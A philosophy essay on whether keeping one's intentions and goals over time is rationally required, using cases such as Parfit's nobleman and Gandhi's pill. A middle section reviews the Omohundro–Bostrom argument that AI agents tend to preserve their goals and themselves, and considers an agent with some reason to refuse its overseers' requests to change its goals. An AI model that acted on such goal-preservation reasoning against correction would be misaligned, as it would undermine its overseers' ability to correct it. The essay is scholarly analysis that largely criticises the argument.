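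John Broome gives past intentions slightly more force than Sartre does. Altner (2021), in *A counterfactual account of diachronic structural rationality*, reports that Broome explains most of what intentions do over time by requirements on a person's attitudes at a single time. Broome adds only a minimal requirement between times, which makes it irrational to forget an intention. If the pianist drinks the second glass because she has forgotten her resolution, she violates this requirement. If she remembers the resolution, reconsiders and repudiates it, she does not. She may be wrong about what she has most reason to do, but she hasn't broken any rational requirement to stick to her earlier intention.

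Altner considers this too permissive. He proposes that a person should reconsider in light of new information if and only if that information would have changed her overall assessment when she first deliberated. The pianist knew before dinner that she would want the second glass, so wanting it is no reason to reconsider, but she should reconsider if the club cancels the performance. People who deliberate carefully benefit from this rule, because the more they foresee, the less can later unsettle their plans. The rule need not commit Clara to drinking the toxin, since Altner is concerned with intentions that rest on a belief that one ought to do the thing, and Clara never believes that she ought to drink. Altner has to defend the special standing of the original deliberation, because at dinner the pianist can grant that she foresaw her preference and still ask why her afternoon assessment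 of it should prevail.

Brian Hedden and Sarah Moss defend a *time-slice* view, on which what a person can rationally think or do at a moment depends only on her mental states at that moment. No basic requirement of rationality relates her attitudes at different times. Hedden adds that a person should treat her attitudes at other times much as she would treat someone else's. On this view, the pianist's resolution is like advice from a well-informed friend. It may be evidence that the second glass is a bad idea, especially since she made it before drinking anything, but it doesn't bind her once she has weighed that evidence.

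The disagreement with Bratman is narrower than it looks. His planning agent identifies *now* with the way she will see matters after the performance. This identification is one of her present attitudes, so a time-slice theorist can agree that ignoring it would be irrational. But Hedden and Moss deny that having made the resolution matters in itself. In their view, a pianist who had resolved nothing, but had the same attitudes and evidence at dinner, would have just as much reason to refuse the second glass.

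Thoma's doubts arise even if rationality can relate different times. Defenders of willpower say that the agent does better by resisting, and Thoma asks by what measure. Most of decision theory uses the agent's own preferences among outcomes. By that measure, Gauthier's test seems to favour refusing the second glass. If the pianist would have drunk nothing without a resolution, then even at dinner she does better with one glass (*K*) than with none (*N*).

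But Gauthier's test is supposed to pick out the best way of deliberating, and Thoma thinks the pianist, unlike Anna, has no fixed measure of what is best. Anna's preferences about the harvest stay the same throughout, while the pianist's change at dinner. The best strategy for the whole evening leads to one glass by her ranking before dinner, but to two by her ranking at dinner. Thoma also finds no plausible way to treat refusing the second glass as a bargain from which her earlier and later selves both gain.

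Another view is that preferences sometimes misrepresent what really matters to a person. If what really matters also changes at dinner, the difficulty returns. If it stays the same, the pianist should refuse because refusing is best by that stable measure, and the elaborate arguments for willpower are unnecessary, apart from one special case. Thoma favours giving up preferences as the measure. Appealing to a stable measure is probably the most natural way to describe the pianist, who cares about music all evening and is briefly distracted from it. But her resolution then only helps her do what she already had most reason to do, rather than making it rational to refuse.

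### A deliberator without human weaknesses

Most reasons for keeping an intention come from human limitations, such as slow thinking, poor memory and unsteady desires. Ferrero (2012), in *Diachronic Constraints of Practical Rationality*, asks which reasons would remain without these limitations. He imagines "frictionless deliberators", who deliberate instantly with full information and whose values never waver. They are not omnipotent, so some of their goals still take time to achieve.

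Suppose such a deliberator wants to learn a long sonata over the winter. She doesn't need to remember deciding to learn it, because each morning she can see at once that she should practise. But Ferrero argues that if she intends at any point to finish learning it, she is still rationally required to believe that, as long as she remains able to, she will go on seeing the point of the activity and approving of it until it is finished. If she expects to lose interest in February, she can't coherently practise the opening in December as part of learning the whole. The requirement has wide scope, so she can also meet it by giving up the intention.

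This shows that planning an extended activity involves a view of one's future approval, even for an agent who could never be tempted. But it doesn't refute the time-slice view because, as Ferrero grants, the requirement relates the deliberator's present intention to her present belief. Only the content of those attitudes extends over the winter.

He adds a requirement for ordinary people, who can't deliberate afresh every morning. For them, a preserved intention is a summary of earlier thinking. If a person has little time and attention to spare, and believes she remembers the intention accurately and that it is still well supported, it is irrational for her to drop it unless she adopts another she considers equally well supported. To judge whether it still has support, she compares her circumstances then and now, without repeating the deliberation. At dinner, after a glass of wine and with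 a friend talking, the pianist is hardly better placed to think than she was in the afternoon, so she has reason to keep her resolution.

Ferrero leaves open whether rationality has some further requirement for strong temptations like the pianist's, in which the person has the same information as before but values it differently. He also disagrees with Broome about forgetting. Ferrero's requirement does not apply to an intention the person has forgotten. He regards systematic forgetfulness as a breakdown in the conditions for rational planning, but doubts that rationality requires a person to preserve each particular intention.

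Bratman has proposed the stronger principle that it is always irrational to drop an intention while remaining confident that one's grounds support it. Ferrero objects that this would forbid a harmless switch between two equally good options. Even if his objection fails, the principle is of limited use to the pianist, because by the time she wants the second glass, she may have lost confidence in her grounds for refusing it.

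### Which later self has to approve

The pianist's resolution therefore binds her rationally, but only slightly. As long as she doesn't reconsider it, she can refuse the glass without being irrational, even though she would accept it if she did reconsider. Once she has properly reconsidered, having made the resolution gives her little reason to refuse. She then needs another reason to distrust her current preference, and the best one available is that she will soon reject it herself. This makes her case much easier than the toxin case, because she prefers to refuse both when she plans and when she looks back, and her preference differs only in between.

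Hinchman doubts that the self who looks back has to be the one who will actually exist. In his example, a person is about to join a cult that will teach her to hate her parents. She still loves them and plans to spend a week with them first to show it. She knows that, once the cult has changed her, she will regret that week for the rest of her life. If expecting regret made an intention impossible, she could not form this one, just as Clara cannot intend to drink the toxin. Yet she obviously can form it, and she can keep to it if she is tempted to spare herself the anguish by acting as though she had already stopped loving them.

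Hinchman concludes that the plan's end is a point of view a person *projects* in making sense of her plan. The cult member projects someone who can still appreciate what she owes her parents, even though nobody like that will exist. Hinchman wouldn't set aside every change of outlook. People often expect parenthood or age to alter their needs, and it can be irrational to plan as if their needs will stay the same. He also holds that only fair regret counts against an intention.

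This handles the cult case but creates another problem. If the pianist may choose which later self to consult, then at dinner she could imagine one who treasures a convivial evening and doesn't mind a few wrong notes. The regret she will actually feel about the second glass rules this out only if her actual future limits which later selves she may imagine. For the pianist it plausibly does, since her values after the performance will be the ones she had before dinner. The cult member's values will not return, and she can dismiss her future regret as unfair only by appealing to the values she is about to lose.

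## The Russian nobleman and Gandhi's pill: acting now against a foreseen change of values

The cult member can spend the week with her parents before she stops loving them, but other plans can be carried out only after the change, by a later self who no longer sees the point of them. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, describes a young Russian nobleman who faces this problem. He expects to inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade before he owns it.

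He signs a legal document that will automatically give the land away, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. Then he asks her to promise to refuse her consent, even if he later asks for it. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist, and regard the man who wants the land back as only his later self. In time his ideals fade, and he asks her to revoke the document. Parfit thinks she might well feel that agreeing would betray the young man she married.

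### Why he does more than intend

Since his ideals may last, the young man can intend to give away the land. But if they fade, his intention will lack the support that the pianist's resolution had.

| | How the person's preferences change | What the person thinks at the end | What holds the person to the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pianist | She wants a second glass for about an hour | She is glad if she refused it | Her resolution |
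| Ulysses | He wants to go to the Sirens while they sing | He is glad that he sailed past | The ropes and his crew |
| Nobleman | He loses his ideals for good | He is sorry to have lost the land | The document and his wife's promise |

Suppose the older man could still keep the estates and gave them up only because he had once intended to. He would regret giving them up and would not regret keeping them, so his intention fails both clauses of Bratman's no-regret condition. The habit Holton describes, of not reconsidering resolutions, would hardly help him either. A person can get through dinner without reconsidering a decision about wine, but the nobleman would have to go years without reconsidering what to do with his whole fortune, with no remaining sympathy for his earlier decision.

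Under Altner's rule, the older man should stick to the plan, because as a young man he foresaw the change and decided in spite of it. But the older man can ask why a decision made by his former standards should still count, and his current values give him no reason why it should. The young man is wise to arrange for the peasants to get the land without the older man's cooperation.

### Ulysses and the wife's promise

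Ulysses' crew ignored his pleas to untie him, and nobody thinks they wronged him. Parfit compares him to a smoker who makes a friend promise never to give him cigarettes, even if he begs. The friend may refuse the smoker because addiction clouds his judgement, as pain, stress or extraordinary temptation can. But most people believe that someone of sound mind can always release others from their promises to him. The older nobleman is calm and well informed, so if his wife may refuse him, it can't be because his judgement is clouded, as Ulysses' was.

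Parfit finds another reason in what he calls the Complex View of personal identity. On this view, a person survives in much the way a nation does. Once historians know how far the English people and their political system continued through the Norman Conquest, there is no further fact about whether the nation survived. What matters in a person's survival is likewise psychological links between times, such as remembering an experience, keeping a character trait, or doing what one earlier intended to do. Parfit calls these direct links *connectedness*, which comes in degrees. Where it is weak, one can speak of an earlier and a later self. On the rival Simple View, identity is a separate, all-or-nothing fact, and every part of a life belongs equally to the same person.

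The wife can then regard the young man as someone who no longer exists. If she had promised a dying friend to look after his children, nobody could release her after his death, because only he was entitled to. She may see her promise to her husband in the same way. Parfit claims only that the Complex View makes this more plausible, not that it follows.

### The case for the later self

The older man can use the same theory in his own defence. Parfit finds it plausible that a promise binds only the promiser's present self, just as nobody can bind another person by promising. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, uses this to argue against the young man. Either the later self is, in the relevant sense, somebody else, and the young man has signed away another person's inheritance, or they are the same, and the older man can release his wife from her promise.

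Parfit could reply that the document is a legal transfer and doesn't work like a promise. A father's will can disappoint his son without making the son promise anything. But a will gives away property its maker owns, and the young man does not own the estates yet.

Beck also points out that the older man has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, traits and projects. His wife made her promise to the whole of her young husband, so the older man may still have some right to release her from it. She has changed over the years too. If twenty years are enough to produce a new self, she may no longer be the woman who made the promise. She may not even be the older man's wife, since marriage also rests on a promise. Beck uses these absurdities to show that Parfit has made the case look much simpler than his theory allows.

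Another way to test it is to reverse the politics. Suppose a young landlord fears that he will turn socialist in middle age, and makes his wife promise to block any gift of land. He can say that his ideals are essential to him just as sincerely as the nobleman can. Anyone who wants the nobleman's wife to stand firm and the landlord's wife to give way is judging the ideals, and gives no special weight to the earlier self. Parfit's wording may encourage readers to judge the ideals. In the *Reasons and Persons* (1984) version, which Beck quotes, the nobleman calls the older man his "corrupted later self". The 1973 version has only "his later self".

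The young man's goals don't seem to have authority over the older man's just because they came first. To show that the older man ought to give up the land, one would have to argue about land and justice. But the young man can protect his plan without winning that argument, as long as he wants the peasants to have the land and has the means to arrange it while he still wants this.

### A pill for Gandhi

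The nobleman guards against the effects of losing his ideals, but sometimes a person can prevent the loss itself. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses it because he doesn't want anyone killed and can see that he would be more likely to kill if he wanted to.

Gandhi compares the two futures by what he wants now, so he refuses the pill. He might be delighted with his new outlook after taking it, but that would count in favour of taking it only if he had to satisfy whichever self would exist at the end. He doesn't need a theory about which self has authority, and since refusing the pill prevents the change, he doesn't need an intention that would survive it.

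He may also dislike becoming a murderous person, even one who never hurts anybody. To separate this from his concern about killing, suppose that taking the pill would save a thousand lives and that he would spend the rest of his life safely locked up afterward. If all he wants is for as few people as possible to die, he should take it. On this line of thought, his peaceful goal is worth protecting because of what he would do without it.

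The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012, 2014) apply this reasoning to agents in general. Their argument for goal preservation can be set out as follows:

1. An agent has a final goal, and it chooses among its options by how well it expects each of them to serve that goal.
2. How well things go by that goal will depend partly on what its later self does, and its later self will act on whatever goals it then has.
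3. A later self with the same goal will usually do more for it than a later self with a different one.
4. The agent therefore usually expects its goal to fare better if its later self keeps it.
5. An agent has a reason to do what it expects to serve its final goal.
6. The agent therefore usually has a reason to make sure that its later self keeps the goal.

None of these steps specifies the goal. This matters to Bostrom because he also holds the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He argues that we can still predict some of what a highly intelligent agent will do without knowing its goal, because some means are useful for a wide range of goals. He calls this *instrumental convergence*, and his examples of such means are self-preservation, goal preservation, better cognition, better technology and more resources.

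### Exceptions to the argument

Both authors allow that an agent sometimes has reason to change its goals. Most of their exceptions are cases where having a goal has effects of its own, apart from the actions it leads to:

- An agent may have goals about its own goals. Bostrom mentions an agent that wants to become one that compassion motivates. Omohundro gives the stranger example of a system that values only the time during which its utility function is zero, and so has to erase the function to achieve anything.
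- Storing a complicated goal may use up resources. If part of it is very unlikely ever to make a difference, both authors say that the agent may do better to delete that part.
- Other agents may be able to see what its goals are. Omohundro suggests that it could deter attackers by giving itself a taste for costly revenge. Bostrom suggests that it could win partners by adopting the final goal of keeping its commitments.
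- Other agents may also care which goals it has, and Bostrom notes that it may then gain by pleasing them.

Anna and Clara could each serve their old goals by acquiring a new final goal. Anna could get her neighbour's help with the harvest if she came to value keeping her word for its own sake and her neighbour could see that she had. Clara could win the million by making herself want to drink the toxin, if the rules allowed it. So the argument supports only the conclusion that agents have *a* reason to preserve their goals, which other reasons may outweigh.

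### From a useful goal to a protected one

Bostrom claims that certain things would help agents with many different goals, and infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Gallow objects to this inference in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire would help him get many of the things he wants, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. Whether it is rational to pursue something depends on what the agent would have to give up, the risk of failure and the alternatives.

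The nobleman, for instance, might keep his ideals by seeing only socialist friends, reading nothing by their opponents and refusing to learn how the estates are run. These measures might work, but he could reasonably think they require too great a sacrifice. One might reply that precautions would have only minor drawbacks for a vastly more intelligent agent. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the drawbacks would be minor is already assuming something about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to leave open.

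Preserving a goal can even prevent an agent from achieving it. In Gallow's example, an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia has two buttons, and her only goal is to press the left one as often as possible. Pressing the left button will make her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right one will make her want only to press the left. If she preserved her present goal, she could never press the left button, which is all she wants to do. She should let her goal change, because she will then press the right button, change back, and be ready to press the left one again.

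Real agents also tend to have more than one goal. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates the claim that something would help achieve a goal from the claim that agents will pursue it. Money would serve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he makes the same point about self-preservation. Staying in existence may serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set, which could include respect for what people want.

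Thorstad writes about power and survival, but his point also applies to goals. Suppose an agent wants to prove theorems and also wants to respect the wishes of the people it works for. If they ask to remove its interest in theorems, keeping that interest would serve the first goal and violate the second. What it will do depends on how much it cares about each. The case is harder if they ask to remove its respect for their wishes. Agreeing would respect their current wishes but make the agent less likely to respect their later ones. Premise 3 gives it some reason to refuse, though perhaps not enough to justify deceiving or resisting them. The argument doesn't show how far an agent will go to protect a goal.

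### Keeping a goal rather than what?

Premise 5 also depends on what it means to serve, or *promote*, a goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* examines the natural answer that an action promotes a goal if it makes the goal more likely to be achieved. This answer requires comparing the action with something else the agent could do. If the comparison is with doing nothing, then doing nothing can never promote a goal, yet Gandhi protects his goal by doing nothing when he leaves the pill on the table.

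Comparing the probability of achieving a goal after an action with the probability just before it doesn't work either. In one of Sharadin's examples, an academic, Artie, is very likely to publish regularly and so starts with a 91 per cent chance of tenure. Publishing only now and then would give Artie a 75 per cent chance, and never publishing almost none. By this comparison, publishing now and then works against Artie's goal, even though it is a fairly good way to achieve it.

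Sharadin proposes that an action promotes a goal only in contrast to some other action. Publishing occasionally promotes getting tenure when compared with never publishing, but not when compared with publishing regularly. On this view reasons are contrastive too, so a reason that sounds alarming may be harmless. For example, a man called Brett has reason to cook and eat people *rather than* cook and eat poison, almost whatever he wants. This is a cause for concern only if he is likely to face that choice.

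Sharadin uses this to criticise the claim that almost any agent has reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. An agent with almost any goal does better with extreme resources than with none, but many goals need only moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. He argues that the case for the claim is no stronger if promoting a goal means making the world fit it more closely.

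Goal preservation does better on this test than resource acquisition, but not in every form. Almost any goal is better promoted by keeping it than by swapping it for its opposite, which is the swap Gandhi's pill would make. A pill that made him fond of chess would hardly affect how many people died, so he would have little reason of this kind to refuse it. The person who wants gum needs that goal to last only until she has paid. It would be absurd for her to guard it for years, or to take extreme precautions when ordinary ones are enough. Whether an agent has reason to protect a goal therefore depends on what would replace it, how long it needs to last and what else the agent could do.

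### Desires drawn at random

Gallow also asks what one could predict about Sia without knowing anything about her desires. He represents her desires by a function *D* that gives each possible outcome a score, with higher scores for outcomes that satisfy her better. An action's expected utility is the sum of these scores, each weighted by the probability of that outcome given the action. He then treats *D* as a random draw that favours no outcome. Every outcome has the same expected score, each score is as likely to be above that value by a given amount as below it by the same amount, and learning one outcome's score reveals nothing about the others.

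Under these assumptions, when Sia makes a single decision between two actions, she is equally likely to prefer either one, whatever the actions are. This is a problem for broad claims about convergence. But the result changes when she can alter the desires that will guide a later choice.

In Gallow's simplest model, Sia first decides whether to keep her desires or change them, and then chooses between two prizes, *a* and *b*. If she changes her desires, she will prefer *a*. Suppose at first that she cares only about the prizes. If she already prefers *a*, she will get it either way, so she has no reason to keep or change her desires. If she prefers *b*, she will get it only by keeping them. So she sometimes has a reason to keep her desires but never has a reason to change them.

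Gallow then allows her to care about the change itself, so that getting *a* with her old desires and getting *a* with new ones can have different scores. Suppose the scores are:

| What Sia does first | Score if she then takes *a* | Score if she then takes *b* |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps her desires | 3 | 8 |
| Changes her desires | 5 | 9 |

If she keeps her desires, she will take *b* and get 8. If she changes them, she will take *a* and get 5 by her present standards. She can't get the 9, because the changed Sia won't choose *b*. So she keeps her desires. With other numbers she might change them, but on average she is more likely to keep them, because she can then take the better of two scores by her present standards instead of the one her new desires would lead her to.

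Gallow concludes that she is more likely than not to keep her desires. If all the scores come from the same distribution, the three outcomes she can reach are equally likely to have the highest score. Two of them involve keeping her desires, so the probability that she keeps them is two in three. With nine prizes it would be nine in ten, and with one prize, which would leave her no later choice, it would be one half. The bias arises because, if she keeps her desires, her later self will choose according to her present ranking.

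It also depends on premise 2, that the changed Sia follows her new desires. If Sia were a resolute chooser like McClennen's, she could plan to change her desires and take *b* anyway, for a score of 9. She would then have four plans to choose from, two of which involve changing her desires. When the scores all come from the same distribution, each plan is equally likely to be the best, so she is no more likely to keep her desires than to change them. In this model, an agent who always carried out her earlier plans would have no general tendency to preserve her desires.

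Gallow notes that an agent who could bind her later self, as Ulysses did, would behave just like a resolute chooser. The nobleman has tried to bind his later self with the document. If it is certain to take effect, the peasants will get the land whether or not he remains a socialist, so the land gives him no further reason to protect his ideals. He has reason to protect them only where he will have to rely on a later self he has not bound.

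Gallow thinks desire preservation is the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. He finds two other biases, towards actions that leave less to chance and actions that lead to more choices later, but no general bias towards survival, better cognition, technology or resources. He assigned probabilities to Sia's desires but not to the decisions she might face, so he can't say how often she would preserve her desires overall. In a more complicated situation, other biases could outweigh the bias towards preserving desires. He grants for the sake of argument that an artificial agent's desires would be like a random draw, though he thinks it fair to suppose that training a system for a task would make it more likely to want to do that task. He also says researchers would need to find out whether such systems have desires at all.

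### Goals that change unnoticed

Gandhi knows exactly what his pill will do, but people usually lose their ideals through many small decisions, such as taking a job or dropping a friend, none of which seems likely to change what they care about. The nobleman could have made each of these decisions well by his socialist standards and still have ended up with different standards.

In *Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making*, Dennis (2020) makes a similar point about artificial agents. An agent that never chooses an action it believes would change its utility function might still choose one that does. To rule this out, it would need a perfect model of the world, which no agent can have. Limited time and memory may also lead it to settle for an action that is good enough, or to prefer a safe option to one with higher expected utility. It might then change its utility function deliberately.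 Omohundro and Bostrom can accept all this and still maintain that an agent has a reason to preserve its goals, but these limits are a serious obstacle to predicting that the goals will last.

Dennis is replying to the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig, who doubts that an intelligent agent's goals must be final. As Dennis reports it, Totschnig's view is that a *fully autonomous* agent can change its goals and does so in light of its values. Totschnig finds it hard to imagine a superintelligent agent that wants to make as many paper clips as possible but can never rethink what a paper clip is or what it is for.

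Dennis agrees that this is hard to imagine, but doesn't think that makes it impossible. She also denies that full autonomy requires an agent to be able to change its deepest goal. Suppose an agent makes paper clips to serve humanity, and starts making something else when it judges that there are enough. Most people would call it autonomous, even though its aim of serving humanity never changes. Totschnig would probably reply that it still isn't free to give up that aim.

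In Dennis's example, the agent gives up only a means to its goal, and Omohundro and Bostrom never claimed that an agent would preserve its means. But it is not always clear whether a final goal has changed or the agent has come to understand it better. Suppose the nobleman tells his wife at fifty that he still cares about the peasants, but now thinks they would gain more from schools and a well-run estate than from small plots. He may have learned something about farming, or he may have found a respectable excuse for keeping his property. To know whether he has preserved his goal, his wife would have to decide what he cared about as a young man, and he may never have settled that himself.

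### The antidote

Suppose someone tricks Gandhi into swallowing the pill, and a doctor then offers him an antidote that would restore his old values. He now wants to kill people, and he can foresee that he would kill fewer if he took the antidote. The reasoning that justified refusing the pill now justifies refusing the antidote.

If a plan had authority over later selves, this reversal would not happen. Gandhi's earlier commitment to non-violence would give him a reason to take the antidote even after he had stopped caring about non-violence. But in the argument for goal preservation, an agent judges each choice by what it wants at that moment, so the argument gives a changed agent no reason to change back. Whether Gandhi was irrational to drop a goal, and how a formal model should represent an agent that can rewrite the standard by which it chooses, are separate questions. Gandhi's non-violence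 was safe only as long as he could refuse the pill. The nobleman's land reaches the peasants because he signed a document while he still cared about them, and because his wife keeps her word.

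## Ronya's cake and Marian's wall: whether dropping a goal is irrational

Gandhi has a reason to refuse the pill, but people often have reasons to do things they can rationally choose not to do. Perhaps he could give up his non-violence without making any mistake in how he pursues his aims. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) defend this possibility for rational agents in general. They reject the claim that a rational agent will tend to preserve its goals because doing so helps it achieve them.

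### The timing problem

Their argument concerns means-rationality and leaves ends-rationality aside. Omohundro and Bostrom can't easily appeal to ends-rationality, because the orthogonality thesis lets a highly intelligent agent have almost any final goal, however pointless. And an agent that did choose its ends for reasons would sometimes find reasons to give one up. If dropping a goal is irrational for every agent, then, means-rationality has to be what forbids it. The argument that it doesn't runs roughly as follows:

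1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has. It requires nothing for the sake of goals the agent doesn't have.
2. Once an agent has dropped a goal, the goal is no longer one of its goals.
3. Until it drops the goal, the agent can take every means that the goal requires of it. Afterwards, it has no such goal to take means to.
4. So an agent that drops a goal need not, at any time, fail to take a required means to a goal it has.
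5. So means-rationality does not forbid dropping a goal.

One of the paper's examples is Ronya, whose goal is to eat cake when someone offers it to her. As she gets ready for bed on Monday, she considers whether to keep this goal and decides to abandon it. On Tuesday a friend offers her cake, and she declines.

| Time | Does Ronya have the goal? | What happens | Has she failed to take a means to a goal she has? |
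|---|---|---|---|
| Monday, before bed | Yes | Nobody presents any cake | No |
| Monday night | She drops it | Nobody presents any cake | No, according to the argument |
| Tuesday | No | A friend offers cake and she declines | No |

If Ronya had kept her goal overnight and then declined the cake, she would have acted against a goal she still had. But she dropped the goal first, so there seems to be no moment at which she makes that mistake.

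Southan and colleagues accept that keeping a goal is usually rational, because an agent is normally more likely to achieve something if it goes on trying. They deny only that means-rationality prohibits dropping the goal, and they don't predict that agents will do so. Ronya need not be short-sighted, since she may know on Monday night exactly what her friend will offer and how she will reply.

Ordinary changes of mind give the argument some support. Suppose a man spends a year trying to become a chess master and then loses interest. Losing interest made him less likely to succeed, but hardly anyone would accuse him of a mistake about the means to his goal. A friend might say that he had given up something worthwhile, but that criticizes his choice of ends.

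### Marian's button

Marian, another of the paper's characters, has the goal of painting a wall blue. In a simplified version of her case, the job takes two days. She knows that if she doesn't press a certain button on the first day, she will lose the goal overnight and never finish the wall. She paints all day, doesn't press the button, and wakes up on the second day with no interest in the wall.

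The *delay objection* is that Marian already made a mistake on the first day, although its effect came later. She still had the goal then, and she could see that she would not achieve it without the button.

Southan and colleagues agree that an agent normally violates means-rationality if it makes sure now that it will later lack something its goal requires. Marian would be irrational, for example, if she threw away her only brush on the first evening. But they make an exception when what the agent will lack is the goal itself. They reason that if Marian abandons her goal, she never fails to achieve it while she has it, because the failure comes only after she has dropped it.

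A critic can answer that an agent is means-irrational when she doesn't take the necessary means to her goal, whether or not she goes on to fail. Someone who buys a ticket and arrives early, but misses the play because the theatre has burned down, has failed without being irrational. Someone who intends to see a play, knows that tickets will sell out today and doesn't bother to buy one is irrational, even if she gets in because a stranger gives her a spare. If keeping the goal is a necessary means to painting the wall, Marian's mistake is to omit that means while she still wants the wall to be blue.

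The critic has the stronger argument, because the reason given for the exception would also excuse people who are clearly irrational. Suppose the young Russian nobleman doesn't bother to sign the document that would give his land to the peasants. They will then go without it when he no longer cares about them, so he will never fail to achieve a goal he still has. Yet he has plainly neglected a necessary means to what he wants. Likewise, a dying woman who wants to leave her house to her niece, and knows that she must sign a will today to do so, is irrational if she doesn't sign it, even though she will have no goals at all when the house goes to somebody else.

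Southan and colleagues' exception, as stated, does not cover these cases, because the document and the will are not themselves goals. But their explanation of the exception depends on when the failure happens, and in all three cases it happens after the agent has lost the goal. They would need some other difference between signing a document and pressing a button. Both are simple actions that the agent can perform now and believes necessary. The button preserves a state of mind and the document transfers property, but it is hard to see why that should matter to someone who wants the result.

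### What Broome's requirement rules out

To see how much the critic has won, we need an exact statement of the rule that Marian is supposed to have broken. John Broome, who holds a wide-scope view of instrumental rationality, gives one in *Rationality Through Reasoning* (2013). His *Instrumental Requirement* has four parts. Rationality requires of a person *N* that:

- if *N* intends at time *t* that *e*,
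- and *N* believes at *t* that, if *m* were not so, *e* would for that reason not be so,
- and *N* believes at *t* that, if she herself did not then intend *m*, *m* would for that reason not be so,
- then *N* intends at *t* that *m*.

Here *e* is the end and *m* is the means. The words "rationality requires" govern the whole conditional, so *N* can comply by no longer satisfying one of the first three parts. In *The extended theory of instrumental rationality and means-ends coherence*, Brunero uses the example of someone who intends to swim in a race tomorrow and believes that to do so she must intend to register online, but doesn't intend to register. She is already incoherent today. Brunero uses such cases against Sergio Tenenbaum, who holds that instrumental requirements come from what a person is already intentionally doing, not from what she merely intends. If Brunero is right, the requirement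 can apply to Marian before she starts painting.

All the attitudes in Broome's requirement belong to the same time, *t*. The end may lie far in the future, but the requirement doesn't refer to the moment of success or failure, or to whether the person will still have the end then. It also doesn't exempt means that work by preserving an end.

Let *e* be that the wall is blue by tomorrow evening, and *m* that Marian presses the button today. She intends the wall to be blue, and believes that unless she presses the button she will lose interest and the wall will stay as it is. This is the last minute in which she can press it, and she knows that she will do so only if she intends to. If she still intends the wall to be blue but doesn't intend to press the button, she now violates the requirement. Earlier in the day, she could have been coherent with no intention about the button, since she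 could have trusted herself to form one in time.

But even in the last minute, Marian can stop intending the wall to be blue. She then no longer satisfies the first part of the requirement, so she needn't press the button. The wall stays unpainted whether she drops the goal today or lets it lapse overnight, but she violates the requirement only if she lets it lapse. This is possible because the requirement is about coherence, not about whether the wall gets painted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise distinguishes between being rationally coherent and doing what one has reason to do. If painting the wall blue was a bad idea, Marian's incoherence doesn't give her a reason to go through with it.

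A narrow-scope rule would not force Marian to press the button either. The rule applies to her only while she intends the end, so she does not violate it if she drops that intention before she has to intend to press the button.

Ronya's change of mind resembles the first of Marian's two courses of action. If Ronya decides on Monday night that she is no longer interested in cake, she drops the goal in making that decision. She never both wants to eat tomorrow's cake and intends to get rid of that wish. So Southan and colleagues are right about Ronya, although the critic is right about Marian as they describe her.

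The cases are more alike if dropping the goal takes time. Suppose Ronya can't lose her interest in cake just by deciding to, so she books a hypnotist for eleven o'clock. At half past ten she still intends to eat the cake her friend will bring, but also intends to make sure she won't want it. She knows she will keep her goal only if she decides to cancel the appointment. Broome's requirement now applies to her, with keeping the goal as the means, and she is incoherent until eleven unless she gives up her intention to eat the cake in some other way.

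Even in a case like Marian's, Broome's requirement calls for preserving a goal only under narrow conditions. Most goals last without any help, so Marian doesn't normally have to intend to go on wanting a blue wall, any more than she has to intend to go on knowing how to paint. The requirement applies only if she believes that the goal will disappear unless she now intends to do something about it, and that the wall won't get painted unless she keeps the goal. If she has already paid a decorator who is certain to finish the job, she can let the goal go. If she thinks that her sister might finish the wall, or that her own interest might come back, then pressing the button only improves her chances, and the requirement doesn't apply. She may still be foolish not to press it, but explaining why would require a theory that covers helpful means as well as necessary ones. Brunero notes that Tenenbaum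 offers such a theory.

### Irrational on the whole but at no moment

The timing problem also relies on the idea that someone who is not irrational at any moment has not been irrational at all. Tenenbaum rejects this. Andreou (2023) examines his claim that a person may be irrational over a period without being irrational at any moment in it.

Someone might plan to learn Italian in a year. Each day she skips practice because she has something slightly better to do and missing one day makes no noticeable difference. At the end of the year she knows no Italian. It is hard to say on which day she went wrong, but she has pursued her goal badly. If this is possible, the last step of the timing problem doesn't follow automatically from the one before it.

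But the example doesn't settle Ronya's case. The person who neglects her Italian wants to learn it throughout the year, so we can judge the whole year by that goal. Ronya has her goal for only part of the time between Monday and Tuesday. We could call her irrational over the two days only if some requirement connected Monday's goal with Tuesday's conduct even after she had rejected the goal. Bratman's norm of stability is such a requirement, but it rests on the drawbacks of reconsidering and the need to coordinate, and Ronya may lose very little on either count by giving up cake.

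Broome's own requirement between times forbids forgetting an intention but allows repudiating one. Ronya remembers her goal and repudiates it, so she complies. Marian's goal disappears while she sleeps, without her repudiating it, much as a forgotten intention does. So she may break this requirement overnight as well as the Instrumental Requirement on the first day. But a person can hardly comply with a rule about remembering while asleep, and the natural criticism of Marian is that she saw the loss coming and did nothing about it.

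### Whether all the ways out are equally rational

On the wide-scope view, an incoherent person must change something, but no particular change is required. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Instrumental Rationality* reports an objection to this "symmetry" among the ways of becoming coherent. A person can satisfy the requirement by intending the means, giving up the end or giving up the means-end belief, but giving up the belief seems less rational than either of the others.

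In the last minute before the deadline, Marian could become coherent by persuading herself that the button does nothing. She has learned nothing new about the button, so she would be deceiving herself. A defender of the wide-scope view can reply that this violates a different requirement, that beliefs fit the evidence, and that the Instrumental Requirement doesn't have to rule out every bad way of complying with it.

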